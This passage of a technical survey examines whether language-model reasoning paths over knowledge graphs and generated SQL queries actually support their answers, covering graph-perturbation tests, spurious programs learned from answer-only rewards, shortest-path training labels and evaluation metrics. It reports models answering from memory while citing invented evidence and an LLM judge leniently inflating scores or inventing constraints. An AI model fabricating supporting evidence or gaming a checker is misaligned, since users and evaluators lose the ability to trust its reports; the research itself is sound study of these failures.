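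The 100 per cent figure follows from the design, because the decoder can only write paths that exist in the graph. The 48.1 per cent figure is more informative, because removing the constraint hardly changed the share of CWQ questions answered correctly, even though more than half of the correct answers then came with a path that didn't exist. In those cases, the system evidently didn't need a real path to find the answer. On WebQSP, by contrast, removing the constraint lowered both the ratio and the share of questions answered correctly.

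The ratio leaves out wrong answers, although GCR's wrong answers also come with existing paths. The ablation, with ChatGPT as the second model, gives an idea of how many there are:

| Version | WebQSP precision | WebQSP recall | CWQ precision | CWQ recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GCR | 80.0 | 76.9 | 61.1 | 66.6 |
| Without the second model | 58.0 | 70.1 | 32.8 | 64.3 |
| Every two-step path given to ChatGPT | 66.3 | 50.2 | 40.8 | 37.9 |

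All the paths in these three versions exist in the knowledge graph. Yet when the system used the first model's proposed answers directly, precision was only 58.0 per cent on WebQSP and 32.8 per cent on CWQ. These figures measure the quality of the paths only roughly. The model writes ten paths per question, so a question with one correct answer may collect several wrong answers. It also writes each answer without restriction, so the answer may differ from the entity at the end of the path.

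In another comparison, which is harder to explain away, they used the same prefix tree with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had no special training. ChatGPT again gave the final answer, and it gave a correct one for 28 per cent of questions, compared with 93 per cent with the fine-tuned model. Every path existed in the graph in both cases, so the difference came from which paths the model chose.

*Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, a master's thesis by Dell'Oro at Politecnico di Milano, evaluates the paths that RoG and GCR produced for 1,462 WebQSP questions. Both methods used a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to generate the paths. About 16 per cent of RoG's relation paths had no instance in the graph, while all of GCR's paths existed. Dell'Oro counted a path as correct if it contained one of the shortest routes from an entity in the question to an answer. By this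 standard, 49 per cent of RoG's paths and 67 per cent of GCR's were correct.

A third of GCR's existing paths therefore failed a lenient test. The test accepts short routes whatever their relations mean, and paths that continue past the answer. It also rejects longer routes that might express the question properly, so the figures don't measure the share of paths that match the question.

### The example of Niall Ferguson's wife

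The main case study in the GCR paper is the question "Who is Niall Ferguson's wife?" The system wrote these paths, shown here with shortened relation names:

```
Without the constraint:
Niall Ferguson → children → Mabel Rose Ferguson → parents → Alyssa Mastromonaco

With the constraint:
Niall Ferguson → children → Thomas Ferguson → parents → Ayaan Hirsi Ali
```

The correct answer is Ayaan Hirsi Ali, and the paper presents the lower path as faithful reasoning. But both paths follow the same relations in the same order, from Ferguson to a child and from the child to a parent. The constraint replaced invented facts with real ones but didn't change the plan.

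This plan looks for people who have a child with Ferguson. A co-parent is not necessarily a wife, since the parents may have divorced or never married, and the plan would miss a wife with whom he had no children. If the graph lists both of Thomas's parents, the same relation path also leads back to Niall Ferguson, so he would be one of the candidates for his wife. A path ending at his own name would pass the existence test, just as the path GCR wrote does.

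When Dell'Oro put the same question to a GPT-4.1 model without any graph, it answered "Amanda Ferguson". The graph path did supply the right name, and a reader who knows that the two are married may see nothing wrong with the path. GCR's training does little to discourage such plans, because its examples are the shortest paths to known answers.

Nguyen and colleagues use a similar path to illustrate valid reasoning. To find Justin Bieber's brother, the path goes from Justin to his father, Jeremy, and then to Jeremy's child Jaxon. The same relations also lead to any sisters and back to Justin. The RoG paper answers the question with child_of followed by has_son, a path that excludes sisters but still returns Justin.

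### Changing the graph to see whether the answer changes

A path can exist in the graph and still have little to do with how the model found its answer. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* examines whether the graph supports a path, not whether the path reveals the model's hidden computation. Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the graph by altering the graph and running the system again.

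Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, before language models wrote plans. Their question-answering models combined a text encoder with a graph encoder, and the graph paths that received the most weight served as explanations. After training the models, the researchers altered the entire graph by swapping relations between facts, replacing relations with implausible ones, connecting facts to different entities or deleting all but ten facts. They also trained a program to choose replacement relations that changed the graph's meaning but preserved the models' accuracy.

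The results depended on the dataset. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one model's accuracy was 66.8 per cent both with the original graph and with all but ten facts deleted, compared with 62.0 per cent for a version without a graph. On CommonsenseQA, the simple alterations lowered the same model's accuracy from 56.9 to about 53 per cent, the same as without a graph. The trained program kept it at 55.2 per cent. So the models used the graph to some extent on CommonsenseQA, but they did not need sensible facts for most of their correct answers on either dataset.

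Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate explanation paths for questions that a model had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the paths' relevance to the question and answer averaged only 0.08 on CommonsenseQA and 0.11 on OpenBookQA, even with the original graph. The raters agreed only slightly, so these numbers are rough. Most of the paths failed on relevance, which is a weaker condition than matching the question.

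The main experiment in Dell'Oro's thesis applies the idea to systems in which a language model writes the path. Dell'Oro replaces the correct answers to WebQSP questions with other names throughout the graph, at four strengths of change, and leaves the relations as they were. In the prompt's example, "Benjamin Franklin" becomes "Thomas Washington" as a slight change, "Yi Zhou" as a significant one and "Benjamjam Franklerford" as a comical one. The strongest change turns most names into eight meaningless characters. The final model then receives the paths and is told to rely solely on them and warned that the answer may be wrong or incomprehensible.

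The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, gave the altered answer and how often the original. On the unaltered graph, it answered 87 per cent of questions correctly with GCR and 80 per cent with RoG.

| Change to the answer | GCR: altered | GCR: original | RoG: altered | RoG: original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 64% | 10% | 50% | 21% |
| Significant | 52% | 11% | 39% | 20% |
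| Comical | 63% | 10% | 42% | 25% |
| Meaningless characters | 24% | 21% | 7% | 35% |

Since the original names were no longer in the graph, answers that used them must have come almost entirely from the model's memory. The full-sized GPT-4.1 did not follow the paths more closely. On a subset of 86 questions, it gave the original answer in 57 per cent of cases when RoG's paths led to meaningless characters. In those cases, a user checking the paths would have found a different answer from the one in the reply.

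The remaining replies matched neither answer and are harder to interpret, because the model may have picked another entity from the paths or made a different mistake. When Dell'Oro counted just the questions for which the system had found a correct path, the share of altered answers rose by only one to eight percentage points. Most failures therefore arose when the final model read the paths, not when the first model wrote them.

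The thesis also tested Think-on-Graph, in which a language model explores the graph step by step, choosing which relations and entities to follow. Think-on-Graph found no path for 77 per cent of questions with GPT-4.1-nano and for half with GPT-4.1, so the experiment is a poor test of whether the method's answers depend on its paths.

Newer models also fall back on memory if the prompt allows it. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 125 questions about Wikidata. Each prompt contained 50 triples, including those the reference query uses. Canedo then replaced all 50 with the triples for another question.

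Replacing the correct triples with wrong ones lowered the F1 score from 0.627 to 0.231 when the prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge. Nearly all of the remaining score came from questions that the models could also answer without a graph. With the wrong triples, they scored 0.551 on those questions and 0.006 on the others. When the prompt told the models to use only the facts provided, the swap lowered the score from 0.579 to 0.005, because they declined to answer. The instruction therefore strongly influences whether a model answers from memory. However, the experiment can't isolate the effect of misleading facts, because the swap also removes the correct ones.

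Canedo scores the models' cited evidence separately from their answers, by checking whether each cited triple appeared in the prompt. A correct answer with invented citations suggests that the model remembered the answer and made up the evidence. If the citations are genuine but the answer is wrong, the model seems to have found relevant facts but failed to combine them. A model that overlooked a date would typically fail in this second way and still get a perfect citation score.

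In most experiments on public graphs, models may answer from memory instead of using the graph. *GraphWalk* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models answered more than 30 per cent of questions on Freebase and Wikidata benchmarks without seeing the graph. *GraphWalk* instead uses randomly generated graphs whose entities and relations have meaningless labels, so a model can find the answers only by exploring the graph. However, these labels also remove an important difficulty in matching the question, which is that a model can confuse relations with related meanings, such as "wife" and "mother of his child".

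A correct answer from memory can also hide a failed search. In a small trial, TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (*TRIAGE*, 2026) saw a capable model answer correctly although the system had not retrieved the evidence. They recommend scoring the retrieved facts before looking at the answer. In their work on CCoR, Liu and colleagues instead score the source of each answer, using the Knowledge Grounded Rate.

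It is also possible to study a model's dependence on its stated steps without changing a graph. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, first work out which earlier steps logically support each later step. They then measure how much the model's prediction of a step depends on its supporting steps, and how much further information it takes from the other earlier steps. For a step A with supporting steps S and other earlier steps R, given the question q, these two amounts are:

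- I(A; S | q), the dependence that the stated reasoning explains;
- I(A; R | q, S), the additional dependence that it does not explain.

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. The method adds up both amounts over the whole chain, including the answer, and treats the unexplained share as unfaithfulness. On mathematical and multi-step questions, answers with a higher unexplained share were consistently more uncertain, but the link with correctness was weak or inconsistent. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that a model relied on its reasoning in the way it stated. The measure can miss answers recalled from memory, because it divides up only the influence of earlier steps, which may be close to zero if a model recalls the answer directly from the question.

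A system can follow its path perfectly and still answer the wrong question. Suppose an experimenter renames Lima as Moreira throughout the film graph. A system that follows the path awarded_to → directed_by from the Dove Prize will then return Costa, Moreira and Weber. The new name shows that the answer came from the graph, and every step of the path exists, but the plan omits the date and nationality conditions. To expose the missing date condition, the experimenter would have to change a fact that only that condition uses. If Film A's release year changed from 2008 to 2018, Costa would become a correct answer alongside Moreira, but the faulty plan would return the same three names. None of these graph experiments makes such a change.

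## Right answers from wrong programs in training

Training can lead a model to write plans like the one GCR wrote for the question about Niall Ferguson's wife. Few datasets include a correct plan for every question, because only people who know the query language can write one. Answers are easier to collect, so many systems learn from questions and answers alone, which researchers call weak supervision. During training, these systems search for programs that return the known answer and treat all of them as correct.

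For the film question, the training data would consist of the question, the table and the answer "Lima". The following query would then count as correct:

```
SELECT director FROM films
WHERE prize = 'Dove Prize' AND nationality = 'Portuguese'
ORDER BY year DESC LIMIT 1;
```

One query asks for the Portuguese director of the latest prize-winning film by a Portuguese director. It returns Lima, because Costa's film is older. A second query, for the director of any film from 2014, also returns Lima. Both queries are spurious. If Weber were Portuguese, the answer to the question would be Lima and Weber, but the first query would return only Weber and the second only Lima.

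A common training objective makes no distinction between these queries and the correct one. For a question x, it maximises

log Σ p(z | x) · R(z)

where the sum runs over programs z, p(z | x) is the probability that the model gives to z, and R(z) is 1 if z returns the right answer and 0 otherwise. Each successful program gets credit in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the model gives the correct query a probability of 1 per cent and the spurious one 4 per cent, and no other program succeeds. The spurious query then gets 80 per cent of the credit.

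Training on other questions may correct the mistake. A model that always looks for the latest film will fail on many questions that say "after 2010", while the correct pattern will keep working. *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (2015) suggests that a system could learn to recognise correct programs as it sees more examples. This depends on the coincidences differing from one question to the next.

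### How many programs return the right answer

In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, Pasupat and Liang (2016) searched all the programs that their rules could build, up to a fixed size, for questions in WikiTableQuestions, a dataset that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia tables. On average, about 25,000 programs per question returned the right answer.

One example uses a table of an athlete's results and the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?", whose answer is Thailand. One spurious program finds the row with the highest time and returns its venue. Another takes the year in the last row, 2008, subtracts one and returns the venue for 2007. Some of the 25,000 programs are different ways of writing a correct one. However, in a sample of 252 questions with hand-written programs, the correct programs averaged only about 3,000 per question, which suggests that most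 successful programs are spurious.

A wrong program is less likely to produce the right answer by chance when the answer is a calculated figure. FinQA (2021) contains questions about companies' financial reports, such as the percentage change in an item, with a reference program for each. It uses execution accuracy and a stricter score, program accuracy, which requires the model's program to be mathematically equivalent to the reference. FinQANet, the system published with the benchmark, scored about 61 per cent on execution accuracy and 59 per cent on program accuracy.

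This two-point gap includes lucky hits and correct programs that differ from the reference. Financial experts had a larger gap, with about 91 per cent of answers correct and 87 per cent of programs matching the reference, and they are unlikely to have reached many answers by luck. FinQANet learned from the reference programs, so its small gap is weak evidence about systems that learn from answers alone.

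### Testing programs on other data

A spurious program will usually fail on some other table. Pasupat and Liang therefore made 30 variants of each table by redrawing the cells within each column. They ran every successful program on the variants and grouped those that gave the same results on every variant, for an average of 1,237 groups per question. They then chose the five variants that best separated the groups and asked crowd workers to answer the question for each. A program had to agree with the workers on all five.

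With perfect answers, which Pasupat and Liang took from the hand-written programs, the test removed 98.3 per cent of the spurious programs. The crowd workers' answers contained mistakes and different readings of the questions. Of 177 questions, these answers eliminated every program for 11.3 per cent and the correct group for 9 per cent. For the remaining questions, they removed 92.1 per cent of the spurious programs. Allowing one disagreement reduced the share of questions left with no program to 3 per cent, but the test then removed only 78 per cent of the spurious programs.

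The test misses wrong programs that happen to agree with the correct one on all five variants. These tend to be strange, such as the program that subtracts a year. Pasupat and Liang measured how well the filter works, but they didn't train a system on the remaining programs to see how much it helps.

In Natural Language Visual Reasoning (NLVR), a system must decide whether a sentence such as "There is a small yellow item not touching any wall" is true of a picture. The system in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues, 2017) writes a program and runs it on a structured description of the picture. A program that gives true or false at random has a 1/2 chance of being right. The dataset already had four pictures for each sentence, so Goldman and colleagues rewarded only programs that were right on all four, which reduces the chance to (1/2)⁴,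 or 1/16.

On the development set, the best system wrote a program that was right on all four pictures for 67.4 per cent of sentences when training rewarded only programs that were right on all four. The figure was 11.2 per cent when training rewarded success on a single picture. A simpler system trained from scratch with the stricter reward reached only 7.1 per cent, so that reward was not enough on its own. The best system also grouped words into categories such as colour and number, started from examples built out of 106 hand-annotated sentence patterns, and stored which program patterns had earned rewards on similar sentences.

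The figure of 1/16 applies to random programs. A program that nearly matches the sentence gives the right answer for most pictures, so it is much more likely to pass. About half of the errors that Goldman and colleagues examined involved objects that had to meet several conditions, where the system left one out or combined them wrongly. For "there is a box with a yellow circle and three blue items", the system wrote a program that checked only for the three blue items. During training, this program would earn the reward unless one of the four pictures had a box with three blue items but no box with both three blue items and a yellow circle.

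### Using the wording of the question

Other filters compare the program with the question's words. *Knowledge-Aware Conversational Semantic Parsing Over Web Tables* (2018) keeps an SQL query only if the parts of its WHERE clause share words with the question. For "Which city hosted Summer Olympic in 2008?", this rules out a query for cities in China. In the film example, it would rule out the query for 2014 but keep the one for the latest film, because "Dove Prize" and "Portuguese" both appear in the question. It also misses omitted constraints, since the remaining conditions can all share words with the question.

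Cheng and Lapata (2018), in *Weakly-supervised Neural Semantic Parsing with a Generative Ranker*, trained a second model to reconstruct the question from the program. This model should assign the original wording a high probability when the program expresses the question's meaning. For "who are coca-cola's endorsers", their system selected a query about nutrients in food before they added the second model, and one about product endorsements afterwards.

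The reconstruction score alone hardly improved the answers. F1 rose from 17.30 to 17.33 on GraphQuestions and from 32.4 to 33.1 on Spades, two sets of questions about Freebase. The scores reached 18.22 and 37.6 when Cheng and Lapata also trained both models on a list of phrases and the relations they usually express. They did not count the spurious programs that remained.

Reconstruction can fail to catch a program that contains all the right conditions but puts one in the wrong place. For example, a query for Portuguese prize-winners who have made any film after 2010 contains everything needed to rebuild the film question. Reconstruction may also miss a consistent mistake, because the second model learns from the first model's programs. If the first model always expresses "wife" as the parent of a person's child, the second can learn to turn this path back into "wife".

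In *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021) compared programs for related sentences. "There is a yellow object above a black object" and "There are 2 boxes with a yellow object above a black object" share the phrase "a yellow object above a black object", so their programs should share the corresponding part. The method uses the model's attention weights to decide which parts of each program belong to the shared phrase, then rewards programs in which those parts overlap.

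This works only if the programming language expresses a phrase in the same way wherever it occurs. The existing language for NLVR did not, since it had, for example, one function for counting colours in the whole picture and another for counting them within a box. Gupta and colleagues replaced such functions with more general ones. On the development set, this change alone raised the share of sentences with a program right on all four pictures from 64.8 to 73.6 per cent, and adding the new reward raised it to 75.9 per cent. On the hidden test set, the two changes together raised the share from 64.3 to 74.0 per cent.

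Most of the improvement on the development set thus came from the language. The reward can't detect a phrase the model misreads in the same way in both sentences, and it has no effect on the parts the sentences don't share.

### Voting on the results

Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, compared the successful programs for a sentence with one another. For NLVR, they ran the programs on about 80 other pictures, taken from training sentences with similar wording. They kept only the programs that matched the most common result on at least 80 per cent of these pictures. The method needs no correct answers for the extra pictures.

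Lee and colleagues checked the filter by hand on 30 sentences. Almost everything it rejected was spurious, but it kept 60 per cent of the spurious programs. Requiring complete agreement removed 82 per cent of the spurious programs, but the trained system performed worse, perhaps because the stricter filter discarded too many good programs early in training. With the 80 per cent threshold, the share of test sentences with a program right on all four pictures rose from 74.0 to 75.2 per cent. On WikiTableQuestions, where they used a different version of the vote, test accuracy rose from 44.4 to 44.8 per cent.

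They also tried giving more weight to programs to which the model assigned a higher probability. This lowered the NLVR score to 72.5 per cent, from 74.1 per cent with an unweighted vote. They suggest that the weighting gave still more support to spurious programs that had already gained probability, the same feedback as in the training objective above.

A vote fails if most of the programs share a mistake. For "There are 2 black blocks", a program for "at least two" received full marks, as did one that only checked whether any box contained an object. The program for "exactly two" scored only 0.62, and the filter would reject it. Lee and colleagues consider "exactly two" the correct reading, but Goldman and colleagues, working on the same dataset, say their system was wrong to read "there are 2" as "exactly 2". Which program is spurious therefore depends partly on how the researchers read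 the sentence.

### Shortest paths as training labels

Systems that write paths through knowledge graphs have the same problem. *Subgraph Retrieval Enhanced Model for Multi-hop Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2022) had no reference subgraphs to train on, so it used all the shortest paths from the entities in the question to the answers. Luo and colleagues train the path-writing model in GCR on shortest paths too, and *Deliberation on Priors* treats them as "gold" paths.

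*Deliberation on Priors* also trains its model to avoid bad paths, which it makes by cutting off the last step of a shortest path, deleting the path for one entity, or swapping the paths of two entities. These changes produce incomplete or misplaced paths. They aren't designed to produce a complete path that reaches the answer for the wrong reason, so the model gets little practice in rejecting one.

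A wrong path can easily reach a right answer because two entities often have several connections. *Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG* (2025) gives the example "Which countries border Spain". A path from Spain to the euro and then to a country that uses it leads to Portugal, which is correct, but the path has nothing to do with borders. If the graph stores a border or a marriage as a separate record between two entities, the correct path also takes two steps, so the accidental path is just as short.

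A path that reaches the right answer by accident may be shorter than the correct one. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025) uses the example "What is the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild?" The correct path goes from Gregory to his child, to his grandchild, and then to the grandchild's status, "saint". Gregory is also a saint, so the shortest path goes directly from him to the answer.

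Cattaneo and colleagues used GTSQA, a set of 32,099 questions about Wikidata, to measure how often this matters. GPT-4.1 wrote each question, the facts needed to answer it and a SPARQL query, which the researchers ran as a check. For questions that need four steps, only 13 per cent of the facts on the shortest paths belonged to the correct reasoning, and those paths left out more than 72 per cent of the facts in the correct reasoning.

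A path can differ from the reference path and still answer the question. To find the country of the Dutch village of Nieuw-Weerdinge, the reference path goes through the municipality of Emmen, but the village also has a direct link to the Netherlands. Cattaneo and colleagues therefore also tested the effect on training by using three systems, each trained once on shortest paths and once on the reference facts. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, wrote the final answers. SR is the system from the 2022 paper, and SubgraphRAG selects individual facts instead of writing paths.

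| System | At least one correct answer: shortest paths | At least one correct answer: reference facts | Relevant facts among those retrieved: shortest paths | Relevant facts among those retrieved: reference facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR | 45.3% | 51.8% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| RoG | 64.2% | 67.5% | 10.0% | 24.0% |
| SubgraphRAG | 75.1% | 78.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The better labels more than doubled the share of relevant facts that RoG retrieved, but they added only three points to its answer score. So answer scores can hide much of the damage that bad labels do to the retrieved evidence. The differences were negligible for one-step questions and grew with the number of steps.

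### Rewards for correct answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own plans during training and receives a reward for each. If the reward depends only on the answer, a spurious plan that reaches the right answer receives the same reward as a correct one. The survey *Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2021) warned that such rewards could mislead a model. An SQL query that omits a condition would also receive the same reward as the correct query if the condition doesn't change the result on the training database.

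Gao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward on Path*, measured how well answers identify the right path. They sampled 200 training questions from each of WebQSP and CWQ for which several paths reached a correct answer, and ranked the paths by how closely their endpoints matched the full list of answers. The top path agreed with the benchmark's reference query for 71.3 per cent of the WebQSP questions but only 22.2 per cent of the CWQ questions, which are more complex. On CWQ, a reward based on answers would therefore usually favour a path other than the annotated one, although some of the alternatives may be valid.

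GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, picked the reference path more often when it scored the paths itself, in 88.6 and 56.5 per cent of cases. The method that Gao and colleagues propose reached 90.2 and 71.8 per cent. It trains a small model to score paths without using any reference paths. The model gets credit if the paths to an answer score well as a group, so it doesn't have to treat them all as correct. It also receives a penalty for each path in proportion to the share of wrong endpoints:

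1 − (number of correct endpoints / number of all endpoints)

In the film graph, the path awarded_to → directed_by and the path from Portugal to its nationals each lead to Lima and two wrong directors. Wrong answers make up 2/3 of the results for both paths, so both get the same penalty. To choose between them, the model has to learn from other questions which relations usually go with which words. It needs the question as input to do this. Without the question, the full system's F1 on WebQSP fell from 81.9 to 62.6.

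Gao and colleagues then compared three rewards for reinforcement learning. Each run started from the same Llama 3.1 8B model, which had already been trained using the path scores, and GPT-4o wrote the final answers.

| Further training | WebQSP F1 | CWQ F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 61.5 |
| Reward for reaching any correct answer | 80.6 | 61.0 |
| Reward for the F1 of the answers | 80.9 | 60.4 |
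| Reward from the learned path scores, for paths that reach an answer | 81.9 | 62.8 |

The two rewards based only on answers brought no clear benefit and slightly lowered the score on CWQ, though the differences are small. A model that had never learned from the path scores did worse, scoring 77.8 and 59.5 after ordinary training on all paths that reach an answer, followed by training with a reward for reaching any answer.

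Gao and colleagues also compared the finished systems' paths with the reference queries. On CWQ, the first path agreed with the reference for 68.6 per cent of questions with their own system, 54.4 per cent with GCR and 44.8 per cent with the system from *Deliberation on Priors*. Like the earlier comparisons with reference paths, these figures only roughly indicate how often a plan matches the question.

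## Comparing queries that return the same answer

When a benchmark supplies a reference query, a program can compare the model's query with it. Most research on this comparison concerns SQL, where the usual score is execution accuracy on one database. The score therefore depends on which rows that database happens to contain. In the film example, the query for the Portuguese director of the latest prize-winning film by a Portuguese director returns Lima, and so does the correct query. One more film separates them:

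| film | year | director | nationality | prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2018 | Rocha | Portuguese | Dove Prize |

The correct query now returns Lima and Rocha, but the spurious one returns only Rocha. Other wrong queries survive the addition of film E:

| Wrong query | Films A to D | With film E | Further film that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest winning film by a Portuguese director | Lima | Rocha | None needed |
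| Date written as "year >= 2010" | Lima | Lima, Rocha | A winning film from 2010 by another Portuguese director |
| Date written as "year > 2011" | Lima | Lima, Rocha | A winning film from 2011 by another Portuguese director |
| Any film by the director after 2010 | Lima | Lima, Rocha | A film by Costa from 2020 that won nothing |

### How execution accuracy goes wrong

Most of this work uses two benchmarks. Spider (2018) has 1,034 development questions about 20 databases. BIRD (2023) has 1,534 about 11 databases, and many of its questions come with a hint that explains a term.

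BIRD's data can hide mistakes, as the first four films do. One question asks for the driver with the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and in text order "11:00" comes before "2:00", so a query that sorts the text treats an 11-minute lap as faster than a 2-minute one. The reference query makes this mistake, but the benchmark's data do not expose it. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) corrected the query and added a lap of just over 11 minutes, so a query that sorts the times as text now fails.

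BIRD's scoring rule misses other mistakes because it treats each result as a set of rows, ignoring duplicates and order. If a question asks for a ranked list, a query that returns the right rows in the wrong order still passes.

Execution accuracy can also mark a correct query as wrong. If a query returns each director with the film's title, its result differs from the reference result, even though it contains the answer. Zeng and colleagues mention differences in formatting and column order as other causes. Jin and colleagues found seven questions in Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor to Spider, where a query passes only if it strips quotation marks from its output, which the questions don't specify. A correct query will also fail if it follows another reasonable reading of the question or if the reference query is wrong.

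### Test suites of invented databases

Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, replace the single database with a set of invented ones. Pasupat and Liang had used invented tables to filter training programs, with crowd workers supplying the answers. Here the reference query supplies them. The method has four steps:

1. A program makes near-miss variants of the reference query by changing one thing at a time. It may raise or lower a number by one, alter a string, swap a comparison or a column, or delete part of the query. Spider's queries have 94 variants on average.
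2. The program generates 1,000 random databases with the right tables, column types and links between tables. Among the random values it mixes constants from the reference query and values close to them.
3. It goes through the databases in turn and keeps one only if it separates the reference query from a variant that no database kept so far has separated. On average, 42 databases remain for each query.
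4. It runs the model's query and the reference query on all the databases it kept. The model's query passes only if the results agree every time.

For the film query, the variants include "year >= 2010" and "year > 2011". To separate both from the reference query, the set of databases needs films from 2010 and 2011 that meet the other conditions. A set that separates all the variants has to test every condition in the reference query, so it will probably also expose mistakes that differ more from that query. For example, the query for the latest film fails on any database with two qualifying directors.

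The set can still miss a mistake that has no counterpart in the reference query. The query that accepts any film by the director can return a wrong answer only if a director has at least two films, and random names in a single table seldom repeat. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their databases may not exercise every part of a model's query.

Spider's original databases failed to separate 5 per cent of the variants from the reference queries. The 1,000 random databases left less than 1 per cent, most of which were equivalent to the reference query anyway. Zhong and colleagues then used the test suites to measure the errors of two older scores on 21 systems:

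- Execution on the original database wrongly passed 6.5 per cent of queries on average, and 9.0 per cent for the worst-affected system. On the hardest questions, these figures rose to 11.0 and 17.6 per cent.
- Exact set match, which compares the clauses of two queries without running them, wrongly failed 2.6 per cent on average and 8.1 per cent at worst. It wrongly passed 0.5 per cent on average.

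In a check of 100 queries that exact set match had marked wrong and the test suites had marked correct, all 100 were equivalent to their reference queries.

These figures do not count wrong constants, an important kind of mismatch. Spider's official score did not check constants, so for a fair comparison Zhong and colleagues tried the reference query's constants in the model's query before testing it. An otherwise correct film query with "year > 2012" would therefore pass even if the reference query used a different year.

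Invented data can also be unrealistic. In a database of basketball results, "team A won" and "team A scored more" mean the same thing to any user, but a randomly generated database may contain a game where only one is true. A query that uses the score instead of the recorded winner would then fail the comparison.

### Comparing the form of two queries

*ETM* (Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi, 2024) compares queries without running them. Its metric, Enhanced Tree Matching, turns each query into a tree of its clauses and conditions, rewrites both trees according to fixed rules, and accepts the model's query if the rewritten trees match.

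Some of ETM's rules deal with trivial differences, such as capital letters and the order of conditions. Another 26 cover different ways of expressing the same request, and many of these apply only if the database's definition guarantees something about the data. For instance, COUNT(*) counts all rows and COUNT(director) counts only the rows that name a director, so ETM treats them as equal only if the director column can't be empty.

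The table gives the range of error rates for seven systems on Spider and five on BIRD, all from before 2025.

| Score | Spider: wrongly passed | Spider: wrongly failed | BIRD: wrongly passed | BIRD: wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | 10.0–23.0% | 0% | 11.1–17.9% | 0% |
| Exact set match | 2.8–6.1% | 3.2–17.5% | 1.1–1.7% | 20.7–28.9% |
| ETM | 0–0.1% | 0% | 0–0.3% | 0.8–2.7% |

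The zeros for execution accuracy follow from how Ascoli and colleagues define an error. They count a query as right if it is equivalent to the reference query, and an equivalent query always passes. They therefore don't count it as an error when a correct query fails because the reference query is wrong.

The rates of wrongly passed queries are also much higher than the 6.5 per cent that Zhong and colleagues found. The two studies tested different systems and treated constants differently. ETM also rejects a query that relies on an assumption the database's definition does not guarantee, even if the assumption holds throughout the actual data. Ascoli and colleagues report that systems based on prompting GPT models often write such queries, though some users would never notice a difference.

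The leading systems on BIRD ranked differently under ETM, the stricter score. SuperSQL had the highest execution accuracy, at 52.1 per cent, followed by CodeS-15B at 51.6. Under ETM, CodeS-15B led with 36.2 per cent, and SuperSQL scored 33.1.

No list of rules covers every pair of equivalent queries, and most of ETM's remaining errors on BIRD involve pairs that its rules don't cover. For example, no rule equates "year > 2010" with "year >= 2011", although the two conditions always agree when years are whole numbers.

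### Language models as judges of equivalence

A language model can recognise equivalent queries without a rule for each case, but it makes mistakes that a fixed rule would not. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 77 pairs of queries from Dataverse, a Microsoft business data platform. People had labelled 56 pairs as equivalent and 21 as different. GPT-4 was right 95 per cent of the time when it called a pair equivalent, but only 64 per cent of the time when it called a pair different.

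Zeng and colleagues later tried GPT-4o on 160 query pairs they had written, half of them equivalent. The first version of their method recognised 49 of the 80 equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted 8 of the 80 non-equivalent pairs. For the second version, they rewrote nested queries as joins and told the model to imagine a small database, work out both results on it, then change the data and repeat. This version recognised 76 equivalent pairs but wrongly accepted 13 non-equivalent ones.

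A lenient judge can raise a system's score. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports 3,840 answers to questions about crime in Chicago, of which 73.5 per cent matched the reference result exactly. A language model acting as judge then examined 676 results that did not match and accepted 459 of them, which raised the score to 85.5 per cent. Its stated reasons were often plausible, for example that a result gave weekday names instead of numbers. But nobody checked its decisions by hand, so the 12 extra points depend entirely on the model's judgment.

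Judges can be too strict as well. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) describes 234 cases for recalibrating a judge. In 148 of them, the judge had rejected a query that was correct according to the consensus labels. Many of the judge's objections concerned constraints it had made up.

### Searching for a database where two queries differ

The test suites could not distinguish "younger than the average dog" from "no older than the average dog", because the two queries return different answers only when a dog is exactly the average age, and random databases rarely contain such a dog. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) uses logical search to look for such cases.

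No program can settle equivalence for SQL in general, so SpotIt limits each table to a fixed number of rows. Take the films table with one row and compare the correct query with the version that says "year >= 2010":

1. The row contains unknowns instead of values: a year y, a director d, a nationality n and a prize p.
2. A program translates each query into a formula. The correct query returns d if y > 2010, n is Portuguese and p is the Dove Prize. The other returns d if y ≥ 2010 and the same two conditions hold.
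3. The program adds the requirement that the two results differ and passes the formulas to a solver, which looks for values that satisfy all of them.
4. The solver sets y to 2010 and gives the row a Portuguese director and the Dove Prize. On this table, the correct query returns nothing and the other returns d.

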